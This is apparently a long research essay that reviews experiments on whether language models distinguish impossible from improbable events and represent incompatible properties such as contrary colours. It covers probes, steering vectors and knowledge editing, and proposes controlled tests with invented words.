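Each comparison used 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs. The 35 models came from ten families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and had been trained only to predict text, not to act as chatbots. They generally gave typical events, such as a doctor discovering the cure, a higher probability than impossible ones. But when the possible sentence used a word unrelated to the context ("guest") and the impossible one used a related word ("medication"), every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time.

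Michaelov and colleagues followed ten sizes of the model Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. The models generally improved on the other English comparisons, but they never rose above chance on this one, and the larger models if anything got worse as training went on. Common words also raised the probability of a sentence, whether or not the event it described was possible.

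Contraries are likely to be an especially hard case for tests based on sentence probability, because the words for them are closely related. After "The ball was red all over and", a model might well give "green all over" a higher probability than "radioactive all over", although only the radioactive ball is possible. This would show that "green" is a more natural word near "red", but not that the model represents a red and green ball as possible.

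All the impossible sentences in this experiment gave an inanimate thing, such as a medication, a role that only a living thing can fill. Lepori and colleagues classify such sentences as inconceivable, so the two groups use "impossible" differently. The experiment is strong evidence that sentence probability is an unreliable measure of possibility. But a model could compute that an event is impossible and still give the sentence a high probability for other reasons, so the experiment is not evidence that models fail to represent the difference between impossible and unlikely events.

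### Modal difference vectors

Lepori and colleagues therefore looked for the distinction in the models' activations. They started from Hu, Sosa and Ullman's collection, which groups sentences that differ in modal category and little else. For example, "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" is impossible, and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" is inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they took four steps.

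1. Run the two sentences of a pair through the model separately.
2. Record the activation at each sentence's full stop, at one layer.
3. Subtract one activation from the other.
4. Average these differences over all the pairs.

They called the result a modal difference vector. Subtraction removes much of what the two sentences share, such as the cake and the baking, and averaging reduces what is specific to any one pair. To classify a new pair, they computed the dot product of each sentence's activation with the vector and assigned the sentence with the larger product to the first category.

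Here is a made-up example with activations of only two numbers, where the first category is improbable and the second impossible.

| | Improbable sentence | Impossible sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Pair 2 | (5, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Average | | | (1.5, 0.5) |

Suppose the sentences of a new pair have activations (3, 0) and (1, 4). Their dot products with (1.5, 0.5) are 4.5 and 3.5, so the method labels the first sentence improbable and the second impossible. Because the method always compares two sentences, it can correctly identify the impossible one even if there is no fixed value above which the model treats a sentence as possible.

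Each model has six vectors, one for each pair of the four categories. The researchers chose the layer for each vector by computing it on four fifths of the sentence pairs, testing it on the rest, and repeating this until every sentence pair had been tested. They then recomputed the vector on all the sentence pairs and tested it on three other collections of sentences.

One of these collections has events that are impossible for biological reasons, such as being born with two wings. In another, the impossible-sounding sentence reorders the words of an ordinary one, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". The third is the English collection that Michaelov and colleagues used, with pairs such as research funded by a traveler and research funded by a microscope. If a vector derived from examples like cakes in freezers also works on examples like people with wings, it does not represent only violations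 of physics.

In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories in the new collections, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat random vectors and the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary text. On the pairs like "traveler" and "microscope", sentence probability was systematically wrong, while the vectors were reliable. The failure that Michaelov and colleagues found thus seems to lie largely in the use of sentence probability as the measure, since the activations contain information about what can happen that sentence probability does not reflect.

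There is less evidence on whether models distinguish improbable events from impossible ones, the distinction that matters most for telling "rare" from "excluded". Of the three new collections, only the one with biological examples contains events that Lepori and colleagues label impossible. The other two contain probable, improbable and inconceivable events.

### Agreement with people about borderline cases

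The vectors also predict where people disagree. Lepori and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used how far each sentence's activation lies along three of the vectors to predict the share of people who would call the event possible. They fitted a second model that used sentence probability instead. The table shows some examples for Gemma 2 9B, with each prediction next to the share of people who answered "possible".

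| Event | People | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| going without sleep for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| going without sleep for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| going without sleep for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The predictions from sentence probability barely change between five hours and five years, while the predictions from the vectors fall along with people's answers. The researchers chose these rows as illustrations, but the vectors also gave better predictions across three whole collections of human judgments.

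It is less clear what the vectors stand for. Lepori and colleagues compared each sentence's position along them with people's ratings of it. The probable–improbable vector mostly followed how likely people thought the event was, and the impossible–inconceivable vector followed how easy the sentence was to picture. The improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, ease of picturing, whether the sentence made sense and whether it was grammatical, which the researchers say makes it hard to interpret. It might represent that an event cannot happen, or combine several ways a sentence can be odd.

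### The order in which the distinctions appear

In Hu, Sosa and Ullman's collection, the models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori and colleagues found this order when they compared small models with large ones, early layers with later ones, and early stages of training with later ones in OLMo 2 7B. Hu, Sosa and Ullman had found the same order in sentence probabilities over the course of training. Children also learn to distinguish the improbable from the impossible only gradually.

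Because this last distinction appears late, experiments on contraries could miss it. A small model, or an early layer of a large one, might treat both the gold sphere and the red and green wall as odd without distinguishing between them. A researcher who examined only that model or layer could conclude too quickly that the model had learned from text only which words are used together.

Models with at least two billion parameters performed much better on the three new collections than smaller ones did. In the smaller models, sentence probability was even the better guide to whether an event was probable or inconceivable. But the number of parameters may not be the cause. Four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, while all five larger ones are much more recent and were trained on far more text. The two-billion threshold, which is very small by 2026 standards, is therefore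 best read as a description of these eleven models.

In a preliminary experiment, Lepori and colleagues also tried to steer two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, by adding a multiple of a vector to their activations as they completed 30 sentences. With the vector for impossible events, Gemma continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "video game" and "snake", where without steering it had written "spoon" and "bottle of milk". But another steered continuation described measuring furniture with a laser, which is quite ordinary. On average, the unsteered model assigned lower probability to continuations produced with the impossible vector than to those produced with the improbable vector, and the lowest to those produced with the inconceivable vector. Lepori and colleagues compared the steered text only with unsteered text, and adding a random vector of the same size might also have made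 the text less probable.

### Broken laws, category mistakes and contraries

None of these experiments concerns contrary properties of one thing. Baking a cake in a freezer breaks a physical law, and baking it in a sigh is a category mistake, because a sigh is not the kind of thing that can contain a cake. A wall that is red all over and green all over is a different case. Walls are the kind of thing that can be red or green, so calling one both is not a category mistake, and no change to the laws of physics would obviously make it possible.

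The red and green wall might count as inconceivable under Lepori and colleagues' definition, since it seems to be ruled out in every possible world. But their impossible–inconceivable vector, which they found using examples about freezers and sighs, could easily miss it. For instance, if the vector responds to how easily people can picture the parts of a scene, it might treat the wall as ordinary, because every word in the sentence is easy to picture.

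A simple experiment would be to take the improbable–impossible vector from a large model, compare its dot products for the red and green wall and for the gold sphere, and repeat this for many such pairs. If the contraries consistently fell on the impossible side, the model would be treating them like other impossible things. If they didn't, the model might still represent the exclusion along another direction.

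Some evidence suggests that models recognise impossibilities that depend on rules rather than physical laws. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied mathematics and programming requests that have no valid answer, such as dividing by zero or finding the cotangent of −540 degrees. They matched each request with an answerable one that differed in a specific feature, then looked for a single direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds before the model writes anything.

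The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen impossible request scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC averaged 0.939 across eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and was never below 0.841. The models could therefore often recognise that a request was impossible, even though they sometimes answered it anyway.

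If Lugg is right that colour has a logical structure with only one value for each point, "red and green all over" is more like a division by zero than a cake in a freezer. But we can't assume that one direction covers all these cases. Du and Hu warn against treating requests that break a formal rule, questions whose answer is missing from the text and questions with a false premise as a single category.

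### A square circle in Gemma 3

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) is closer to a test of contraries. Lee took 17 cases from philosophy, logic and linguistics, and wrote five versions of each: a standard statement, three rewordings, and a similar but coherent control. One is a plane figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its control is "A square is drawn inside a circle". Another is an object that is entirely red and not red, and its control is an object that is red on one side and not on the other. Red and not red are contradictories, so of these two cases only the square circle tests contraries. Most of the other cases are of other kinds, such as "This sentence is false" and the ship whose planks have all been replaced.

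Gemma 3 4B, a small model that Google trained to follow instructions, had to label each of the 85 statements coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It chose the expected label for 47, or 55 percent. It labeled 58 statements paradoxical, including 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls.

If we count only whether the model called a statement coherent, it was right 82 percent of the time. But a program that never answered "coherent" would be right 80 percent of the time, because 68 of the 85 statements are not coherent. Lee therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on coherent statements and the accuracy on the rest. The model's answers scored 0.67 on this measure, and the program would score 0.5.

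Lee then trained linear probes to distinguish coherent statements from the others, using the activation just before the model began its answer. He kept the five versions of each case on the same side of every train-test split, so that no probe was trained on one wording of the square circle and tested on another.

| What the classifier read | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| activations before the first layer | 0.50 |
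| activations at layer 12 | 0.69 |
| activations at layer 18, the best | 0.79 |
| activations at the last layer | 0.76 |
| length of the text | 0.54 |
| words and pairs of words | 0.49 |
| short sequences of letters | 0.52 |

The best probe did considerably better than length or wording alone, and shuffling the labels within each case suggests that this was not luck, even allowing for the number of layers tried. The probe also did better than Gemma's own answers, so Gemma's activations seem to contain more information about coherence than its answers reveal, although Gemma, unlike the probe, was not trained on these labels.

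Lee acknowledges an important confound in this result, that the controls are the only coherent statements. The probe could be detecting any difference between the controls and the statements they accompany. Many of the incoherent statements are famous, such as the one about a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves, whereas the one about a barber who shaves villagers on request is not. The poor scores for words and letters make it unlikely that the probe relied on shared vocabulary, but they don't rule out that it relied on differences in fame or tone, which a language model would detect.

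The probe was also never required to classify a merely improbable statement as coherent. It separated coherent statements from philosophical puzzles, and could have put a statement about a gold sphere a mile wide in either group. Lee presents his results as evidence of a reproducible structure in the activations, but says they do not establish a single concept of impossibility or show how the model reaches its answers. He thinks the model may register a broad disturbance more readily than its particular source.

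For future experiments, Lee recommends pairs of statements in which the coherent one is not always the control, tests of whether a probe trained in one domain works in another, and artificial worlds whose rules the prompt states. Artificial worlds would suit contraries well because the prompt could use invented words, so the model would have no earlier usage to rely on. For example, a prompt could describe one world in which nothing can be both "morv" and "tilp", and another in which things could be both but none are. However, a probe that distinguished the two worlds might still be responding only to the word "can".

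### Controls for a probe of contrariety

The most basic control is for how expected the text is. *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs* (Shi, Hauer and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictions between sentences correlate with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. A probe for impossibility might therefore be detecting only surprisal. A researcher should match the possible and impossible descriptions for word frequency and surprisal, and report how well surprisal alone classifies them. If surprisal alone classifies 85 percent correctly and the probe 87 percent, the probe adds very little information beyond surprisal.

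Wording and layout must also be controlled. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. The probes reached 100 percent accuracy, but each kind of reasoning came from a different collection of questions, and the researchers concluded that the probes were detecting the format. In a test of contraries, phrases such as "all over" and "at the same time" must occur as often in possible descriptions as in impossible ones.

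A probe might also succeed by using information about only one of the two properties. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* deals with a similar problem in mathematics, where an object can be an instance of a concept in one structure but not in another. Zero, for example, leaves other numbers unchanged in addition but not in multiplication. Among statements about a single object, the probe had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the model. When the researchers averaged out information about the structure, the AUC fell to between 0.41 and 0.43, so the probe must have been using information about the object and the structure together.

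For contraries, carefully chosen pairs achieve the same thing. One example uses two colours and two textures, each said to cover a whole wall.

| | green | smooth | rough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | impossible | possible | possible |
| **green** | | possible | possible |
| **smooth** | | | impossible |

Suppose the model only added up a separate contribution from each word. A linear probe would then assign numbers r, g, s and h to red, green, smooth and rough, and would reject a pair if its two numbers summed to more than some threshold t. Rejecting both impossible pairs requires r + g > t and s + h > t, so all four numbers must sum to more than 2t. Accepting red with smooth and green with rough requires r + s ≤ t and g + h ≤ t, so the same four numbers must sum to at most 2t. No numbers can meet both requirements, so a linear probe can succeed on these six pairs only if the model has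 already computed something about the two properties together.

The model might still have computed only that red and green are words of the same kind. Testing it on a few more descriptions would expose this and other shortcuts.

| Description | Correct label | Shortcut that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sauce is sweet and sour. | possible | reject two values of one determinable |
| The sphere is solid gold and a mile wide. | possible | reject whatever writers never describe |
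| The flag is red in one half and green in the other. | possible | reject any two colours |
| The tabletop is perfectly square and perfectly round. | impossible | reject only what resembles the colour sentences |

The gold sphere is the most important of these, but philosophers have written about it so often that a model may have learned that particular answer. A researcher would therefore need many combinations that are possible but that no one has described, such as a chalk cathedral painted turquoise or a cube of frozen honey as tall as a house. These descriptions should have the same surprisal as the impossible ones, and some should appear only in the test.

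If a probe trained on colours and textures passed all these tests on shapes, that would be good evidence that the model represents contraries as more than properties people don't ascribe together. If the model had learned only the pattern of usage, its activations would give the probe no basis for accepting the honey cube and rejecting the square and round tabletop. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent the exclusion at a different layer or word position, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

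## Changing one property inside the model and watching its contraries

A probe may read from a model's activations that a ball is red, or that a description is impossible, even if the model never uses that information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change an activation or a weight and check whether the model's answers change to match.

A probe can detect a property accurately even when its direction does not reliably change what the model reports. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* describes probes trained to detect six colours in three models that handle both images and text. The probes were more than 99 percent accurate, but using their directions to change the colour that a model reported succeeded in only 3.7 percent of attempts in two of the models and 61 percent in the third. Directions computed by averaging activations succeeded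 in 85 to 96 percent of attempts.

If adding "red" at one layer has no effect, the model may still use that information elsewhere. In an experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model moved an agent towards a goal, and researchers replaced the model's activations with ones from a situation in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them at one layer never changed the model's next action in 456 runs, but replacing them at every layer always did.

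### Adding "red" to a ball of unstated colour

The most direct test of exclusion would add one property inside the model and see what happens to its contrary. It has four steps.

1. Give the model a text that leaves a ball's colour open, such as "Ann took a painted ball from the box."
2. Compute a "red" direction. Average the activations at the object's word in many texts about red things, then subtract the average for the same texts without the colour word.
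3. Run the text about Ann again, adding a multiple of this direction to the activation at "ball".
4. Ask in separate runs whether the ball is red all over, green all over, round and heavy.

The separate runs keep the properties from competing in one softmax. If the model represents red as excluding green, the results should look something like these made-up ones.

| Question | Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after adding "red" |
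|---|---|---|
| Is it red all over? | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Is it green all over? | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Is it round? | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Is it heavy? | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a model has only learned not to write "green" of a thing the text calls "red", changing its activations to mark the thing as red should not change its answer about green, because the word "red" never appears in the text. But the model could also have learned not to call a thing green whenever its activations mark the thing as red. The change would then make "green" less likely and leave "round" and "heavy" alone, just as it would in a model that represents the exclusion. A fall in "green" is therefore evidence against the first kind of disjoint usage but not the second.

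To rule out the subtler kind, a researcher could repeat the test with properties that could occur together but never do. Under either hypothesis, adding "solid gold" to a sphere of unstated material should lower the probability the model gives to the sphere being a mile wide. The predictions differ for a story in which gold is plentiful, where only a model that represents incompatibility should treat the mile-wide gold sphere as possible while still ruling out that the red ball is green all over.

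Another check is to subtract the red direction. If a ball is equally likely to be any of eleven colours, learning that it isn't red should raise the probability of green only from 9.1 to 10 percent. If the model's probability for "green" instead rose to nearly 100 percent, the model would be treating the two colours as contradictories.

Adding a red direction can also reduce green simply because of how the researcher computed that direction. Suppose six colours have directions of equal length at right angles, and the researcher defines "red" as the average for red things minus the average for all six colours. The second average contains one sixth of each colour, so the difference is five sixths of red minus one sixth of each other colour. Adding it therefore subtracts some green directly, before the model does any further computation. The averaging method in *The Geometry of Representational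 Failures in Vision Language Models* subtracts a global mean, so its colour directions may well have this property. Subtracting the average for things of unstated colour instead avoids the problem.

Even then the two directions may overlap, so the researcher should also remove any part of "red" that lies along "green" before adding it. If "green" still falls, later layers must have lowered it; if not, the overlap was responsible. The overlap could be an accident of fitting many features into limited dimensions, or it could be how a single slot for colour works.

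### Falls that are only side effects

Adding a direction usually changes more than the researcher intended. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and concision, in three models. They steered each model towards one behaviour at a time, and a separate model scored all 67 behaviours in the resulting text from 1 to 4. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a reliable side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

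Random directions are too weak a control for the test with the ball, because almost any meaningful direction might lower "green" more than a random one does. A better control would add the direction for "wooden" or "old" at similar strength and check that "green" falls much less than it does when "red" is added.

Ong and colleagues also found that two properties often have opposite side effects on each other. Pushing one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but pushing it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of properties that reliably affected each other, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. Exclusion is symmetric, so if adding "red" lowers "green", adding "green" should lower "red". If only one lowers the other, the drop is more likely to be a side effect.

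Properties can compete inside a model even when they are compatible. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL, adding the direction for one emotion raised that emotion's score by 5.34 and lowered the scores of the others by an average of 1.55, although people can be sad and angry at once. Something similar may happen in models that generate images. *DifFRACT* (2026) interprets one feature as actively suppressing "cat" features when the prompt asks for a dog, although a picture can show both animals. Sweet and sour are therefore a useful control here too. If adding "sweet" lowers "sour" as much as adding "red" lowers "green", the model may simply make similar properties compete.

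The added direction might also make the word "no" more likely and have little to do with colour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes checking this by keeping the direction fixed and changing how the answers are written. A researcher could have the model answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, then swap the letters. If the direction has changed how the model represents the ball's colour, the model's answers should switch letters too.

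### Experiments that replace one attribute with another

Nobody seems to have run the test with the ball, or any other experiment that adds one property and then tests separately for its contrary. The closest is the colour experiment in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. It used 60 photographs of objects such as a red rose. To make a model identify the rose as blue, the researchers measured how far each activation lay along the red direction, subtracted that amount of red and added the same amount of blue. Across 300 such edits, the models usually named the new colour.

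The researchers removed the red themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have dropped it. They also asked for the colour in one word, which allows only one answer. To test exclusion, they could add blue to the rose without subtracting red, then ask "Is it red all over?" and "Is it blue all over?" in separate runs.

A second experiment did use separate yes-or-no questions. The researchers replaced one coloured shape with another, for example a red square with a blue triangle, in images that contained several shapes. They counted an edit as successful only if the model reported the new shape, no longer reported the old one, and still reported a third, unedited shape. Edits using directions from averaged activations succeeded in 78 and 75 percent of cases in two of the models and 36 percent in the third. But an image can contain both a red square and a blue triangle, so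 the experiment would not test exclusion even if the edit only added the triangle. In real photographs, changing only an object's shape worked at best 20 to 26 percent of the time, depending on the model, so square and round would be a harder pair to test than red and green.

Another group of experiments tests the prediction that "round" and "heavy" do not change. *RAVEL* (2024) is a collection of tests in which researchers change one attribute of an entity and check that its other attributes stay the same. They might try to make a model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. The score combines how often the intended attribute changes with how often the others don't. *SAEBench* (2025) reports a score of 0.87 for its best reference method, which researchers trained specifically for the task. According to *MIB* (2025), swapping the whole activation changes the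 country correctly in around half of cases or fewer, while a method that learns which part to swap is highly accurate at the middle layers.

So researchers can already change one property inside a model and leave others mostly unchanged. But the tests of these changes ask which country Paris is in, and "Japan" replaces "France" because the model gives only one answer. Separately asking "Is Paris in France?" would show whether the model also rejects France.

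### Linking two colours to one ball

A model that reads "The ball is red and the box is green" has to keep track of which colour belongs to which object. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) investigates this by replacing activations and checking which attribute the model then gives each object. The paper proposes that the model adds a shared vector, called a binding ID, to the activations of an object and its attribute. "Ball" and "red" would carry one ID, and "box" and "green" another.

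*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test of this theory. When the question is about the ball, the researchers subtract the average vector for the first ID and add the average for the second. They count a flip if the model answers with the box's attribute. They compute the averages on half of the objects and test on the other half, so a flip can't depend on the particular words used to compute the averages.

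This method could test exclusion if researchers added the second ID without subtracting the first, which might link the ball to both red and green. As a control, they could do the same with "The ball is red and the box is heavy", which would link the ball to two compatible properties. If the model accepted "red" and "heavy" together but settled on either "red" or "green", it would be treating the two pairs differently even though the intervention was the same. The texts should mention few objects, because models lose track of longer lists. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, found that recall had typically fallen halfway to chance at three assignments in older models and at 16 in newer ones.

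A researcher also has to decide where to intervene. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that models collect the relevant information once the question is clear, rather than updating a record of each object as they read. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about objects that swap places. The word "ball" might therefore be too early a place to look for a slot that holds one colour, so the researcher should also try adding "red" where the question refers to the ball.

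Conversations in which a user changes a request support this. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight models that had to act on the latest version of a request. After a change, a probe choosing between the old and new values could still identify the old one where the user had first mentioned it, with 87 to 90 percent accuracy. This is partly because later words can't alter the activations of earlier ones in these models. But the old mention also still had some influence. When Dokme and Heck blocked the model from using it, the value's log-probability relative to the other value fell by an average of 14.66 while the value was current and 6.31 after the user had replaced it.

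So a new value weakens the old one without erasing it, and the model has to select one of them when it acts, sometimes wrongly. *When Context Changes* (2026) gave models texts that repeatedly changed the values of several variables, then asked for the current value of one. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were an old value of the same variable and two were values of a different variable. The models evidently grouped values by variable, as a slot would require. But they had to name a single value, so the errors don't show whether they would have accepted the old and new values together.

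### Whether a new fact displaces the old one

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to replace a fact it has learned. For example, an edit might make a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". If models treated the two answers as mutually exclusive, we might expect adding the new one to remove the old one.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that two common methods, ROME and MEMIT, suppress the old answer instead. After editing, three models almost always preferred the new answer. The researchers then looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits, and tested it on edits not used to find it. Removing this set, which made up 4.5 to 15.3 percent of the weights in an edited layer, made the models prefer the old answer again in 68 to 82 percent of cases. Because the set was the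 same for every fact, removing it could not have supplied the old answers, which must have survived in the rest of the model.

This is good evidence about how the edits work but poor evidence about whether the model represents exclusion. Curie discovered polonium as well as radium, so someone who came to believe that she discovered krypton would have no reason to stop believing that she discovered radium. The methods also make the new answer more likely in the same way whether or not it is compatible with the old one. A better test would compare relations that allow one value, such as a person's place of birth, with relations that allow several, such as the languages a person speaks. After each edit, researchers would ask about the old value separately. If the model rejected the old birthplace but still accepted the old language, it would be distinguishing exclusive from compatible values.

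Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat editing as a problem of rational belief revision, or how someone should change their other beliefs after learning something new. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on artificial sentences about people and things, then compared its answers after each edit with those of an ideal reasoner. The ideal reasoner has one probability distribution for each pair of subject and relation. To calculate it, the reasoner starts with a count of one for every possible value, adds one for each sentence it reads, and divides by the total.

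Suppose there are three universities, and seven sentences say that a woman studied at Harvard. The probabilities are then 8/10 for Harvard and 1/10 for each of the others. Hase and colleagues can give an edit the weight of 1,000 sentences. If the edit says that she studied at Yale, Yale's probability rises to 1,001/1,010, or 0.991, and Harvard's falls to 8/1,010, or 0.008. Harvard's probability falls without any evidence against it because the probabilities have to sum to one.

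This result is right for colours but not for universities, since a person can study at two. The ideal reasoner treats every relation as exclusive, so a model's agreement with it would not show that the model knows which relations are exclusive. Hase and colleagues recognise a version of this problem in other researchers' data, which give "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession although a Google search lists 13 professions for him.

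The model fell far short of the ideal. After an edit it always completed the edited sentence correctly, but when the edit should have changed another fact, such as the person's likely occupation, it got that fact right only 1 percent of the time. It also failed to match the probability of a sentence to the probability of the claim that the sentence is true, and the average mismatch rose from 0.40 to 0.52 after editing. A model like this would probably not reject an old value just because it had learned a new one. However, this model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues note that it seems never to have learned what words such as "not" mean.

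Larger models sometimes treat an edited answer and the original one as mutually exclusive. In an example from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), researchers edited the model Qwen3 to say that Japan's official language is Swedish. While reasoning about a question, the model first recalled Swedish, then wrote that in reality the language is Japanese, and answered "Japanese". Its reasoning did not mention that Japan might have two official languages, as Finland does. This is a single example, and the phrase "the official language" already suggests that there is only one.

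Contradictory facts are also harder to train into a model. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, taught GPT-2 models 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more. When the later facts contradicted what a model had learned, training took about twice as many passes through the data and destroyed much unrelated knowledge. New facts that didn't contradict anything did far less damage. But those facts were about invented people, while the contradictory ones changed an answer about a familiar person. The difficulty might come from changing the answer to a familiar question, not from the contradiction. Adding a compatible fact about a familiar person, such as a second language, would help separate these explanations.

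### An experiment with invented words

A model has already seen real words used in ways we don't know, so the clearest test would teach it new ones. Suppose researchers write documents about 15,000 stones from an imaginary island. Each stone's surface has a "sarn", a "plont" and a "vush", each with three possible values. Norl and pesk are both values of sarn, tamb is a value of plont, and lirk is a value of vush.

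| | Norl and pesk | Tamb and lirk |
|---|---|---|
| How documents introduce them | two values of sarn | a value of plont and a value of vush |
| Stones with each property | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Stones with both | 0 | 0 |
| Stones with both, if independent | about 1,667 | about 1,667 |
| Documents that compare a stone of each kind | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Other combinations of properties from different respects, such as norl with tamb, occur freely. No document says that any combination is impossible. The two pairs are therefore equally frequent and equally disjoint, and differ only in whether a pair's two properties answer the same question about a stone.

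Earlier studies have used most of the parts of this design. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) describes adding sentences with coined words to natural training text, to control how often and in what contexts each word occurs. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) used sentences such as "a klarbu is a pimjon", made from random syllables, and averaged the results over ten sets of words in case some resembled real ones. The stones would need the same precaution, and in half the runs tamb and lirk should be the pair that shares a respect. The documents needn't be very realistic, since *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a model learns false facts from artificial documents mainly when the documents agree with one another and state the facts directly.

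The model should already know ordinary English, so that it can work out that sarn behaves like colour and can understand suppositions. The table gives the predictions for a model that has learned the documents well.

| Test | Incompatibility: norl and pesk | Incompatibility: tamb and lirk | Disjoint usage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new stone has one property. Does it have the other? | no | probably not | no for both pairs |
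| Suppose a mason can give a stone any surface that is possible. Could one have both all over? | no | yes | same answer for both pairs |
| A reliable witness reports one stone with both. | doubts the report, or takes it to mean different parts | accepts it | same response for both pairs |
| One side has one property and the other side has the other. Is that possible? | yes, though not all over | yes, as it was before | same change for both pairs |
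| In the supposition, researchers add one property's direction to a stone. Could it have the other too? | no | yes | same answer for both pairs |

The hypotheses predict the same result for new stones, so that test only checks whether the model has learned the pattern, which it may not have. In *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (2019), networks that had learned strictly one-to-one pairings did not apply that rule to new items.

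The test with a witness has to measure whether the model treats a lirk tamb stone as possible, rather than whether it expects the next tamb stone to be lirk. After 5,000 tamb stones, none of them lirk, a simple estimate of the chance that the next is lirk is 1/5,002, or 0.02 percent. Seeing one lirk tamb stone raises the estimate to 2/5,003, or 0.04 percent. A model that tracked frequencies would learn from that stone that lirk tamb stones can exist, but would still not expect another.

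If the model gave the same answers for both pairs, the documents might be the cause, because English also has respects whose values mix, such as taste. Researchers could add a fourth respect whose values sometimes occur together in one stone. In a second version of the documents, they could state that sarn allows only one value, as colour does. If the model still accepted a supposed stone that was both norl and pesk all over, it would have failed to apply a rule stated in the documents.

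### Activations the model would never produce

Any intervention may put the model into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common methods often do this. Some of these differences are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that such a pathway can produce the behaviour the researchers hoped for. For example, "green" might become less likely after researchers add "red", even though nothing in the model's normal processing links the two.

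This is a serious problem for interventions that force red and green onto one surface, because texts almost never put a model in that state. It is less serious for the ball whose colour is not stated, because a red ball is ordinary. Researchers can take the activation at "ball" from a real text about a red ball and put it into the neutral text, instead of adding an artificial direction. If they add a direction, they should use the smallest amount that makes the model call the ball red as reliably as it does after reading "The ball is red all over". *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that stronger steering generally causes more side effects. Grant and colleagues propose a training method that keeps altered activations closer to normal ones.

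The compatible properties "round" and "heavy" provide a further check, because the model's answers about them would probably change too if it were simply malfunctioning. If adding the direction lowers "green" about as much as the written sentence does, an abnormal pathway is a less likely explanation, though still possible.

### Whether a strong disposition is enough

Suppose a model does not call a norl stone "pesk", even for new stones, in hypothetical cases, after conflicting reports, and when researchers alter its activations. A critic could argue that grasping incompatibility is nothing more than having a strong enough disposition to exclude one property when the other is present.

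The critic is right that representing incompatibility requires no further inner ingredient, but wrong that it depends on the strength of the disposition. A man may be so strict about not wearing brown shoes with a black suit that nobody will ever see him do it, yet he knows that he could, and he can follow a story in which he does. Similarly, a model could give "The stone is tamb and lirk" a probability of one in a trillion and still allow for a mason making such a stone. Another model might give "The stone is norl and pesk all over" a probability of one in a hundred, to account for writers' mistakes, and still reject the combination under every supposition. There is better reason to say that the second model represents incompatibility, even though its disposition against the combination is weaker.

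If a model were disposed to rule out norl together with pesk in suppositions unlike any it had read, but to allow tamb together with lirk in the same suppositions, it would be hard to say what it lacked. One could still say it had learned a very detailed pattern of usage, but that pattern would include the difference between properties that never occur together and properties that can't.

Such a model's answers would not show whether it uses a single slot for sarn or a separate rule for each pair of values, because different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour (*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, 2026). Interventions could distinguish the two. Disabling the slot should impair the model's inferences about every value of sarn, while disabling the rule for norl and pesk should leave its inferences about other pairs intact.
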